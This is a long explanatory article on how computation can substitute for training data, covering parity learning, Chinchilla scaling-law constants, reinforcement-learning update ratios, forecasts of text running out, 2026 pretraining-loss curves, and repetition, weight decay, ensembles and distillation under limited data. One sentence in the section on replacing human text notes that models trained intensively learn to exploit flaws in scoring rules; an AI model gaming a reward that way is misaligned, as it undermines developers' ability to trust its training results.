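For 10 switches out of 1,000, the right-hand side is 1.3 × 10²³. A network with a million parameters that makes a million updates would need at least 10¹¹ samples to succeed reliably. With a thousand times as many parameters, it might need only 10⁸. Accepting a one-in-a-thousand chance of success could also reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of a thousand.

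The formula gives only a minimum, but the team also proved that extra computation can replace data in some networks. In their construction, each neuron starts out connected to a few randomly chosen inputs. A neuron that starts connected to the right switches needs far fewer samples to pick them out, and a wider network, with more neurons side by side, is more likely to contain one. At one extreme, the network's width doesn't depend on n, and the number of samples grows as nᵏ⁺¹. At the other, the number of samples grows only slightly faster than n², and the width grows as nᵏ.

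Edelman and colleagues then ran about 200,000 training runs on ordinary two-layer networks, varying the width from 10 to 100,000 neurons and the training set from 100 to a million samples. Wider networks succeeded with less data. With barely enough data to succeed, networks needed many more updates and often memorised their samples long before they suddenly learned the rule. Wider networks also tended to do better on 16 real tabular classification tasks, but they beat a well-tuned conventional method on only some of them.

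These results show that sample efficiency and compute efficiency can diverge by an astronomical factor, but not that they do so for language. Parity is about as hard to learn gradually as a rule can be, while a language model can improve steadily by learning which words are common, then which words go together, then some grammar. For language, the best evidence on how computation trades off against data comes from measuring real training runs.

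### The Chinchilla law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, data and computation. The best known comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a study that trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The formula is

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training data.

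The study found that the best way to use computation is to increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion as the computation budget grows. To test this, the team trained a model called Chinchilla with as much computation as the earlier Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

The published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a chart, then fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the original lead authors confirmed, and that rounding had made the printed values even less accurate.

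| Constant | Original, before rounding | Corrected | Standard error of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The corrected constants imply a compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the team had used for Chinchilla. The original constants imply about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the method under various disturbances and found that the practical advice still applied.

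### What an infinitely large model would save

The law gives a simple way to calculate how much data a bigger model can replace, though it is old and developers now have better data and methods.

Start with a compute-optimal model. By the 6 × N × D rule, making the model 1% larger and cutting its data by 1% leaves computation unchanged. The larger model reduces the size penalty by about α%, and the lost data raises the data penalty by about β%. If one effect were bigger than the other, a different mix would be better, so at the optimum they must cancel:

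α × A/Nᵅ = β × B/Dᵝ

The size penalty is therefore β/α times the data penalty. Now let the model grow without limit, so that the size penalty vanishes. The data penalty can then rise to 1 + β/α times its old value without making the loss any worse. Since this penalty is proportional to 1/Dᵝ, the data can shrink by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

A, B and E have dropped out. The answer is 8.5 with the original exponents and 7.1 with the corrected ones.

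Patel makes this argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* and estimates the data saving at about tenfold. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve from the models, because they learn from thousands to millions of times less data. An infinitely large compute-optimal model might reduce a 75,000-fold gap in words to about 10,000-fold.

The brain is finite, so the popular explanation needs a separate test. According to the corrected law, a network with 100 trillion parameters, one for each synapse, would match the loss of Llama 3.1 405B with 8.6 times less data, but training it would take 29 times as much computation. Llama's developers used different text, so this is only a rough guide. The brain's size may well help it learn from less data, but in current models most of the benefit of greater size would run out long before they reached human sample efficiency.

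### How well does the argument hold up?

The tenfold limit applies to a model that starts out compute-optimal. Developers often overtrain, training a smaller model on more tokens per parameter than would be optimal, usually to make it cheaper to run. Such a model has a larger size penalty, so enlarging it can save more data. The next table shows how much data unlimited growth would save from several starting points.

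| Starting model | Data saved, original constants | Data saved, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |
| A tenth of the optimal parameters for its data | 39 times | 27 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 15 trillion tokens | 5.8 times | 11 times |
| 2.5 billion parameters, 12 trillion tokens | 180 times | 360 times |

The model in the last row comes from the European Commission's guidelines, assuming that none of its training data was repeated. It is so heavily overtrained that a much larger model could match it with far less data. But it saw 60,000 times as many words as a person encounters, so even after that saving the gap would be well over a hundredfold.

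If a person's sensory experience counts as 100 billion tokens, Llama 3.1 had only 150 times as much data, and unlimited growth would cut that ratio to between 14 and 26. Patel's conclusion would still hold, but by a much smaller margin than when only words are counted.

Also, nobody has trained anything close to an infinite model. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for alternative constants that fitted each set at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training run. The resulting estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. The difference between 7.1 and 8.5 therefore deserves little trust.

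The general conclusion is more reliable than the exact numbers. For a compute-optimal model, the formula never gives a saving greater than e^(1/α), whatever the value of β. With either value of α above, that limit is below 20. A 75,000-fold saving would require α to be less than 0.09, about a quarter of the fitted value. That seems extremely unlikely given the standard error in the table, although Mlodozeniec and Frei's results suggest that such errors may understate the uncertainty.

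If anything, the formula may overstate how well large models do with limited data, because it assumes that cutting the data raises the loss by the same amount at every model size. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained for many epochs on at most 400 million distinct tokens, and found that the loss rose more in larger models.

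The law's most important limitation is that it covers only one way of using computation. It assumes a single pass through the data, as *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) points out, and scaling laws for repeated data need extra terms. It also assumes a fixed training method. The formula doesn't describe a program that rereads its data, writes its own exercises or searches for the rule behind a puzzling passage. The calculation is good evidence that size alone doesn't explain human sample efficiency, but it doesn't rule out that enough computation could.

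### More updates from the same experience

Reinforcement learning allows a more direct test, because experimenters can substitute computation for data by raising the updates-to-data ratio, the number of network updates per new environment step.

Rybkin and colleagues fitted a curve to this trade. For a given score, they found that

steps needed ≈ minimum + (b/ratio)ᵃ

where a and b are constants that depend on the tasks and the target. The second term shrinks as the ratio rises, but the minimum stays. They fitted separate curves to two collections of simulated control tasks, in which a program learns to make figures such as a cheetah or a humanoid run, stand or walk. The table works out what those curves imply, with a ratio of 1 as the baseline.

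| Updates per new step | Data, DeepMind Control | Computation, DeepMind Control | Data, OpenAI Gym | Computation, OpenAI Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 86% | 1.2 times | 73% | 1.2 times |
| 4 | 77% | 1.6 times | 55% | 1.4 times |
| 8 | 72% | 2.2 times | 45% | 1.8 times |
| No limit | 64% | No limit | 28% | No limit |

Making eight times as many updates per step takes only about twice as much computation. One reason is that the program needs fewer steps. Another is that the best batch size, the number of stored steps used in each update, gets smaller as the ratio of updates to steps rises. With large batches at a high ratio, the program reuses the same experience so often that it overfits, doing well on stored experience and badly on new experience.

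On the Gym tasks, doubling the updates saves over a quarter of the data for about 15% more computation, which would be worthwhile on a real robot. But each further doubling saves less. By these curves, even with unlimited updates the program could save only a third of its data in one collection and just under three quarters in the other.

Fu and colleagues added network size to the curve:

steps needed ≈ minimum + (b/ratio)ᵃ + (c/size)ᵈ

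This formula closely resembles the Chinchilla law, with one penalty for each way of using computation, which shrinks as more computation is used that way. Raising the ratio and enlarging the network work best together. For the same computation, programs that raised only the ratio needed 26% more data on average than programs with the best mix, and those that enlarged only the network needed 11% more. The paper suggests starting with a larger network and a slightly higher ratio. The formula's predictions were off by about 10% on average for the settings used to fit it, and by 18% for settings outside that range.

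Neither change removes the minimum, which Rybkin and colleagues attribute to the intrinsic difficulty of the task. That explanation seems too strong, since they estimated the minimum from particular algorithms. Another algorithm might have a lower minimum on the same task, such as one that also learns a model of its world and practises inside it, as EfficientZero and Dreamer do.

### Moving along a curve and shifting it

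On a chart of data against computation, each algorithm has a curve showing the combinations that reach a given level of performance. Users move along the curve by changing the number of updates or the size of the network. Once they have removed any waste, they can use less of one resource only by using more of the other. A better algorithm has a curve closer to the origin, so switching to it can reduce both.

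The switches are an extreme example. Given the same 1,010 error-free observations, a search through every possible set and Gaussian elimination both find the answer, but elimination does about 10¹⁴ times less work. No adjustment to the search would have achieved this reduction, which required someone to notice that the observations were equations.

Smaller shifts are common. In the neural network experiments on parity, Edelman and colleagues got a large improvement just by starting each neuron with connections to two randomly chosen inputs instead of all of them. The networks then needed fewer samples and fewer updates, and succeeded more often. On control tasks, Fu and colleagues found that batches eight to sixteen times too large raised the data requirement by 30%. Larger batches also take more arithmetic per update, so correcting the batch size saves both data and computation.

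Changing the network's starting connections worked because it built in a correct assumption, that only a few inputs matter. Some of what looks like a better learning algorithm may therefore be knowledge built in beforehand. This makes a human's position on the chart harder to interpret, since evolution may have given humans a lot of such knowledge.

Some limits may also apply to every possible algorithm. If computer scientists are right about noisy parity, any algorithm that solves it needs an enormous amount of computation, however much data it has. Nobody has proved a comparable limit for learning a language or a trade, so we can't tell from theory how much algorithms for those tasks could still improve.

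The chart narrows down what could explain human learning. On Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation, a person uses less data and less computation than Llama 3.1. If the two had reached the same performance, the person would have to be on a better curve, through either a better algorithm or a better starting point. At the top of Carlsmith's range, the person uses less data but nearly three times more computation, so the brain might simply be using extra computation in place of data. It would have to do this in a way that enlarging today's models doesn't allow, because a brain-sized network on the Chinchilla curve would use 29 times more computation than Llama and still need more than a trillion tokens.

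## Is text running out for language models?

A method that learns from less text by using more computation will become far more valuable to developers of large language models if they use up all the text they can collect. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has twice forecast when this will happen.

### How Epoch AI made its forecasts

In a 2024 forecast, Epoch compared the world's supply of usable text with the amount developers are likely to want. It counted only public text written by people, excluded text too poor to be worth training on, and then raised the total to allow for repetition, since a model can keep learning from the same text over several passes. The result was about 300 trillion tokens (90% confidence interval 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion), 20 times the size of Llama 3.1's training set.

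Epoch projected demand in two ways. It extrapolated the past growth of training sets, and it calculated how much text a compute-optimal model would need given the expected growth in computation. Combining the two projections gave an 80% confidence interval of 2026 to 2032 for when developers would be training on the whole stock.

The worry is that training sets are growing much faster than the supply of text. The amount of text on the web grows by about 3% a year, so it would take 23 years to double. The computation used for pretraining has been growing about fourfold a year. A compute-optimal developer divides extra computation equally between parameters and tokens, so four times the computation means twice the text, and training sets would double every year. At that pace, even a large error in the estimated stock of text makes little difference to when it runs out. If there were 1,000 trillion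 usable tokens instead of 300 trillion, they would last less than two years longer.

Epoch's 2022 forecast was more pessimistic, predicting that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It assumed that such text was an even mix of web pages and curated material, such as books and scientific papers, and put the stock at about 10 trillion tokens. In 2023, Penedo and colleagues found that carefully filtered web pages could make better training data than curated collections. Because the web is much larger than those collections, Epoch raised its estimate fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues found the same year that models could train on the same data several times with little harm, which multiplied the effective stock by another two to five.

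These changes multiplied the estimate by 10 to 25 without anyone publishing more text. With demand doubling every year, an increase of that size adds three to five years, and Epoch's date for running out of high-quality text did move from 2024 to 2028. Another advance in filtering text or training on it repeatedly could move the date again.

### How overtraining moves the date

Epoch calculated that the stock of text would be enough to train a compute-optimal model with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, an amount it expected developers to reach in 2028. But many developers overtrain their models, which uses more text.

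By the 6 × N × D rule, a developer who wants a hundred times more tokens per parameter for the same computation must use ten times as many tokens and a tenth of the parameters. If training sets double every year, a tenfold increase in demand means text runs out just over three years sooner.

Epoch's dates in the table below agree with this arithmetic. The last two columns apply the same rule to a model that uses 10²⁶ FLOP, starting from 20 tokens per parameter.

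| Tokens per parameter, compared with the optimum | Stock fully used, Epoch's forecast | Tokens for a 10²⁶ FLOP model | Parameters of that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2028 | 18 trillion | 910 billion |
| 5 times more | 2027 | 41 trillion | 410 billion |
| 100 times more | 2025 | 180 trillion | 91 billion |

Choosing between these rows is a business decision. Epoch built a simple model of developers' revenues and costs, and found that overtraining by as much as a hundredfold could be most profitable, depending on how strongly demand responds to better models. Meta had overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 about tenfold.

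### How much text do developers use now?

Llama 4 Scout has the largest training set of the open models listed earlier. Its 40 trillion tokens are 13% of Epoch's central estimate. The most capable models may use much more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, refer to hundreds of trillions of tokens of pretraining data and say that developers overtrain frontier models by up to a hundredfold. If so, some developers may already be close to the limit, as the bottom row of the table would suggest.

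On the other hand, computation hasn't grown as Epoch's projection assumed, at least at Anthropic. Most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Epoch's projection of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, with fourfold growth a year, implies about 3 × 10²⁷ for 2026, more than thirty times higher. Most of these Claude models also used less than the lower of the two rough estimates given earlier for a frontier model. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would need 180 trillion tokens if overtrained a hundredfold, which is below Epoch's central estimate of the text available but above the bottom of its range.

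Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports his explanation that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any single training run. The developer would still need enormous amounts of computation for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

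If Kaplan is right, demand for text could grow much more slowly than Epoch projected. But the computation figure isn't enough to work out how much text Anthropic used, because training a small model on a lot of text can take as much computation as training a large one on less.

### Loss kept falling

If text were scarce enough to stop progress in pretraining, the loss should stop falling. For a time, something like that seemed to be happening. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes headlines that scaling was dead and disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

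In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures for the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. The models were all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that companies should use pretraining loss to compare models and agree on safety standards.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains loss, also called log-perplexity, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over every token in the test. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for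 the correct token. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to 47%.

The other figures in the next table come from overfeed.news for GPT-4 and from 机器之心 for the later models. The capability scores use Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | |
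| GPT-4 | 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | |

OpenAI made little progress on this measure in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except with the larger GPT-4.5, as the blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Then the loss began to fall quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of the evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to the record. The first falls by 0.022 a year, and the second, which begins in February 2026, falls by 0.156 a year, about seven times faster. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och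 kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). At the old rate, the improvement from o3 to Astra would have taken more than six years.

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. Its shape can be compared with that of OpenAI's curve, but the figures can't, because each company uses its own test data and units. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279. Claude Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released, later reached 0.237. An internal model from November has a loss of 0.225.

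From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the internal model of November, it fell about twice as fast, at 0.043 a year, though seven months is a short period from which to estimate a trend. Techkoll reports that METR also finds a faster fall at Anthropic in 2026, but that the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had not been as flat beforehand.

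### What caused the fall?

OpenAI's chart plots loss against the date. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP, and a chart showing the amount and origin of the training text would be just as useful. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI used more computation, better algorithms, or more and better data.

The loss figures alone reveal little about what caused the improvement, as the Chinchilla law can show. Suppose the whole drop came from extra computation. With the corrected exponents, a compute-optimal developer who uses ten times more computation removes about a third of the loss above the floor E. Reducing the loss from 0.902 to 0.761 would then take 2.6 times the computation if the floor for OpenAI's code were zero, but 34 times if it were 0.6. The true floor is unknown, and the exponents may be different for code. A better algorithm or a cleaner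 training set could also have had the same effect as any increase in computation in that range.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, offers an explanation based on OpenAI's recent history. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, gw argues, and then fixed the problem. The company's co-founder Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the product of two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI also had spare computation, so it could follow Spud with several larger runs in quick succession. On this account, much of the steep fall is delayed progress. Averaged over the four years from GPT-3.5 to Astra, the loss fell by about 0.06 a year, which lies between METR's two rates. Anthropic's smoother curve fits this explanation quite well, since Anthropic had less of a delay to make up.

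Some of the fall could also come from the way OpenAI measured it. Recent models learn from more code, so a test on code might exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov tested this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measuring the loss of 19 models with public weights on web text, code and a mixture of other material. The three measures agreed closely, which suggests that testing on code made little difference, although the study included none of OpenAI's closed models. thezvi suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens, but that change came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, too early to explain a break in 2026. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, so noise is harder to rule out.

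Techkoll reports that two broader measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, show no break at the time of the acceleration. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, so capability can rise steadily while loss falls in bursts.

The records show that pretraining was still improving at the end of 2026, but this evidence doesn't establish how much human text remains. A developer could run out of new text and still lower its loss for a while by enlarging the model. Technical problems could also stall a developer that has plenty of text, as gw thinks happened to OpenAI.

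### Better data or better models?

Patel and Han separated the effects of data and algorithms by training models with recipes and text from different years, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they used one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the text ran from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted) to Ultra-FineWeb (which its makers filtered from a far larger crawl with a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model).

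Patel and Han scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss would not have been a fair measure when the training data varied. They repeated runs to reduce the noise. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. A model trained on the 2025 text could match one trained on the 2019 text using a twelfth of the computation. The two gains were largely independent, so they multiply to roughly 44-fold.

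This is also a gain in sample efficiency. If the developer keeps the same ratio of parameters to tokens, training with a twelfth of the computation takes about 3.5 times fewer tokens. The learning algorithm stays the same, but the model learns more from each token.

The gain probably came from better text rather than more text. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a compute-optimal model has about 290 million parameters and needs about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contained in 2019. Unless Patel and Han overtrained their models, they could have used OpenWebText without repeating any of it. The experiment therefore measures how much better selection helps a developer who already has enough text.

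That advantage may shrink for frontier models. Llama 3.1 used nearly four million times as much computation as the largest models in the experiment. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can absorb much more of it. Strict filtering also reduces the supply of text. Keeping only the best tenth of 300 trillion tokens would leave 30 trillion, which a developer would have to repeat many times to fill a larger training run. Patel and Han expect this repetition to give worse results than using a bigger dataset of lower average quality.

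The experiment may also undervalue better algorithms. Many of them matter mainly because they keep the training of huge models from becoming unstable or running out of memory, problems that are rare in models with a few hundred million parameters. Some help little or not at all in small training runs but help more as runs get larger, as Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 could therefore be quite different, or even reverse, at 10²⁵ FLOP.

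Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data, though they think AI companies use it widely. They have no particular reason to expect it to be a poor substitute for human text, but they note that if it were, the main source of progress in pretraining would eventually stall, because developers can only improve a fixed collection of text so far.

### Replacing human text

A developer that has used the whole stock of text has several ways to continue, the simplest of which is to keep enlarging the model while the data stays fixed. Epoch estimated that this could give as much improvement as increasing the compute for compute-optimal training by up to a hundredfold, after which progress would level off. The Chinchilla constants given earlier imply a smaller limit of about fiftyfold.

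Other kinds of data could also help. Epoch excluded images and video from its estimate. It treats one image or one second of video as roughly 30 tokens, so 300 trillion tokens would take nearly three billion hours of video. Epoch also excluded private messages, which it considered unlikely to be used at scale because of legal obstacles and because rival companies hold them on separate platforms.

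Synthetic data doesn't depend on a stock of existing text, but making it takes computation. Suppose a model with N parameters generates text to train another model of the same size. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes 6N. If the developer keeps every token, each one takes a third more computation than a token from the web. If it keeps one in ten, it uses 20N on generation and 6N on training for each token kept, which is more than four times the computation for a web token. If it keeps one in a hundred, the figure is 34 times, which a developer short of text might gladly accept.

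In 2024, Epoch thought synthetic data had reliably improved models only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. A program can often check the answers in those fields, so the developer can discard the mistakes. Reinforcement learning also benefits from automatic checking. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, which combine tasks with rules for scoring the model's attempts. A flaw in a scoring rule can do real harm, because intensive training teaches the model to exploit it.

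The table of OpenAI models shows how much this kind of training can add. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores rise from 127 to 149. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also share a loss of 0.279, while their scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

Ivanov estimated the size of this effect in the 19 open models, which appeared between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that pace (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) didn't require better pretraining. Some of the improvement may have come from using more computation on each answer, and the proportion may differ for closed models.

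Training data can therefore keep growing after human text runs out, even if people write new text too slowly to matter. Developers can add synthetic text and scored attempts for as long as they can pay for the computation. Their models would then become more sample-efficient, measured by the amount of human text they need, even if each one took more computation to train. Replacing human text this way is easiest where a program can check whether an answer is good, and much harder where the developer has to pay an expert to judge it.

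## How far can existing methods stretch a fixed stock of text?

Developers designed most of today's language models while text was plentiful, so they had little reason to use it sparingly. If text becomes the main constraint, they will train models differently. A brain-like algorithm would then have to be more sample-efficient than language models designed for scarce text, which is a harder test than beating Llama 3.1. Researchers have begun to study how good such models could be by training on a small, fixed amount of text with increasing amounts of computation.

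### Repeating the text

The obvious way to stretch a dataset is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested this on models with up to 9 billion parameters and training runs of up to 900 billion tokens. With the same compute, making up to four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as training on entirely new text. A developer with one trillion tokens could therefore do nearly as well as one with four trillion.

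Further passes helped less and less. The team described this with a formula for how much new text the repeated text is worth:

effective data = U × (1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R\* is a constant that sets how fast the benefit of repetition fades. If R\* is set to 15 for illustration, four epochs are worth 3.7 times the original data and 16 epochs are worth 10.5 times, and more epochs can't raise the value above 16 times the original data.

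In practice, too many passes over the same text harm a model because it overfits, although this formula predicts only that extra passes eventually stop helping. A passage contains general regularities, such as plural subjects taking plural verbs, and accidents, such as the name of one restaurant's owner. In a single pass, learning an accident is almost useless because the model never sees the passage again. When the training program repeats the text, learning the accident improves the model's predictions on every pass. After enough passes, most of the remaining improvement on the training text comes from memorising accidents. This changes parameters that the model also uses for everything else, so its predictions on new text get worse.

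### Unlimited computation, 200 million tokens

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could be if its developer had 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation. They began with the usual methods. More epochs helped a 300-million-parameter model for a while, then raised its loss. Larger models helped only slightly, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss they got this way was 3.75, which means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 2.4%.

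The next step was to increase weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update, so a parameter stays large only if the training text repeatedly reinforces it. Thousands of sentences reinforce a rule of grammar, whereas an accidental detail may appear in only one passage, so weight decay tends to remove what the model has memorised and leave the general patterns it has learned. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed 3.2, about 30 times as much.

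They also readjusted the number of epochs and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, for every size of model. Larger models then did steadily better, following the curve

loss ≈ 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. Since any finite model falls short of what unlimited computation could achieve, the team compared methods by the limit of the curve, here 3.43.

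This curve flattens much sooner than the Chinchilla law, whose exponent for model size is about 0.35. At 1.4 billion parameters the loss is within 0.04 of the limit, so a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would do almost no better. The curve is based on only four model sizes and one small dataset, but it is further evidence against the idea that size alone makes people sample-efficient.

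An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models, did better than one ever-larger model. Kim and colleagues trained each model in the ensemble separately, with different random starting parameters and the text in a different order. Averaging partly cancels mistakes that only one model makes and keeps what all the models have learned. Each model may also pick up on different clues in the text. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the 3.43 limit.

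An ensemble works best when each member makes about twice as many passes over the text as the best-tuned single model, with half the weight decay. The members then overfit a little more, but in different ways, so averaging removes much of the damage.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Data saved, compared with usual training |
|---|---|---|
| Usual training, best result | 3.75 | |
| One model, growing without limit, with strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
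| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 | |
| The same, with settings chosen for ensembles | 3.27 | |
| Unlimited number of models, growing without limit | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last column estimates how many times as much text the usual method would need to reach the same loss. All the figures below the first row are extrapolations. For models the team actually trained, the multiple was 2.09 for the best single model and 3.75 for an ensemble of five. By the 6 × N × D rule, training the single model took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The ensemble took about ten times as much computation, assuming that each member made twice as many passes over the text, but less than doubled the data saving.

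Kim and colleagues repeated the work with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. As the text increased, the loss fell at about the same rate for every method, so they expect the fivefold saving to persist on larger datasets. The prediction calls for some caution because they fitted one curve to the number of models, a second to the limits of the first, and a third to the limits of the second.

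An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to run as one of its members. Distillation avoids most of that computation. The team had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a single new model of the same size on a mixture of generated and original text. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, and the new model reached 3.36. The best 300-million-parameter model trained without the generated text had a loss of 3.57, so distillation kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. Distillation requires more computation during training, but the new model takes no more to run than any other model of its size.

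Distillation works even when the teacher is a single model of the same size as the student. A 300-million-parameter student taught this way outperformed its teacher and matched the 3.43 limit. This is surprising because the teacher's text adds no facts to the original 200 million tokens. One explanation is that the student combines what the teacher learned with what it learns itself from a new random start, much as an ensemble of two models would.

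The methods also worked on a more practical problem, when Kim and colleagues further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion averaged 39.2%. The team calls this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but the comparison favors the ensemble because the model with more text kept its original settings. Using smaller batches had alone raised the score of a model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

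### When more computation makes a model worse

Not every developer can afford to approach these limits, so it helps to know how best to use a given amount of computation. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-pass runs, used it to predict the others as if repeated text were new, and measured how far the predictions fell short. The simplest version of their law adds one term for this shortfall:

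overfitting penalty = P × R × N/U

P is a constant that depends on how the model trains, and R is again the number of epochs after the first. Doubling the model's size or halving the amount of text doubles the penalty. More detailed versions of the formula fit better, and in the most detailed one the penalty grows faster than linearly with the number of repeats.

Lovelace and colleagues' law leads to larger models and fewer epochs than earlier laws. For 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the Chinchilla law gives a model with 700 million parameters trained for ten epochs, which reached a loss of 3.02. The new law gives 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, which reached 2.88. Muennighoff and colleagues had advised smaller models and more epochs, and Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to that team's use of Chinchilla constants fitted to someone else's training runs. Those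 constants explained only 71% of the variation in the single-epoch results, and refitting them raised this to 99%.

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the constant P by about 70% but slightly increased the loss of models trained on the text only once. It is therefore worth doing only when there is enough computation for repetition to matter. The next table gives the results for 250 million tokens, with the model size and number of epochs calculated from the law in each case.

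| Training FLOP | Loss, weight decay 0.1 | Loss, weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.15 | 3.13 |
| 5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.13 | 3.08 |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.14 | 3.01 |

In the last row of the middle column, doubling the computation made the result slightly worse. Baron and colleagues showed in October 2026 that the earlier recipes generally had this problem, including the one with stronger weight decay. The only ways to use more computation were to enlarge the model or repeat the text, and with weight decay fixed, both increased overfitting. On 100 million tokens, the earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, and its loss rose with further computation.

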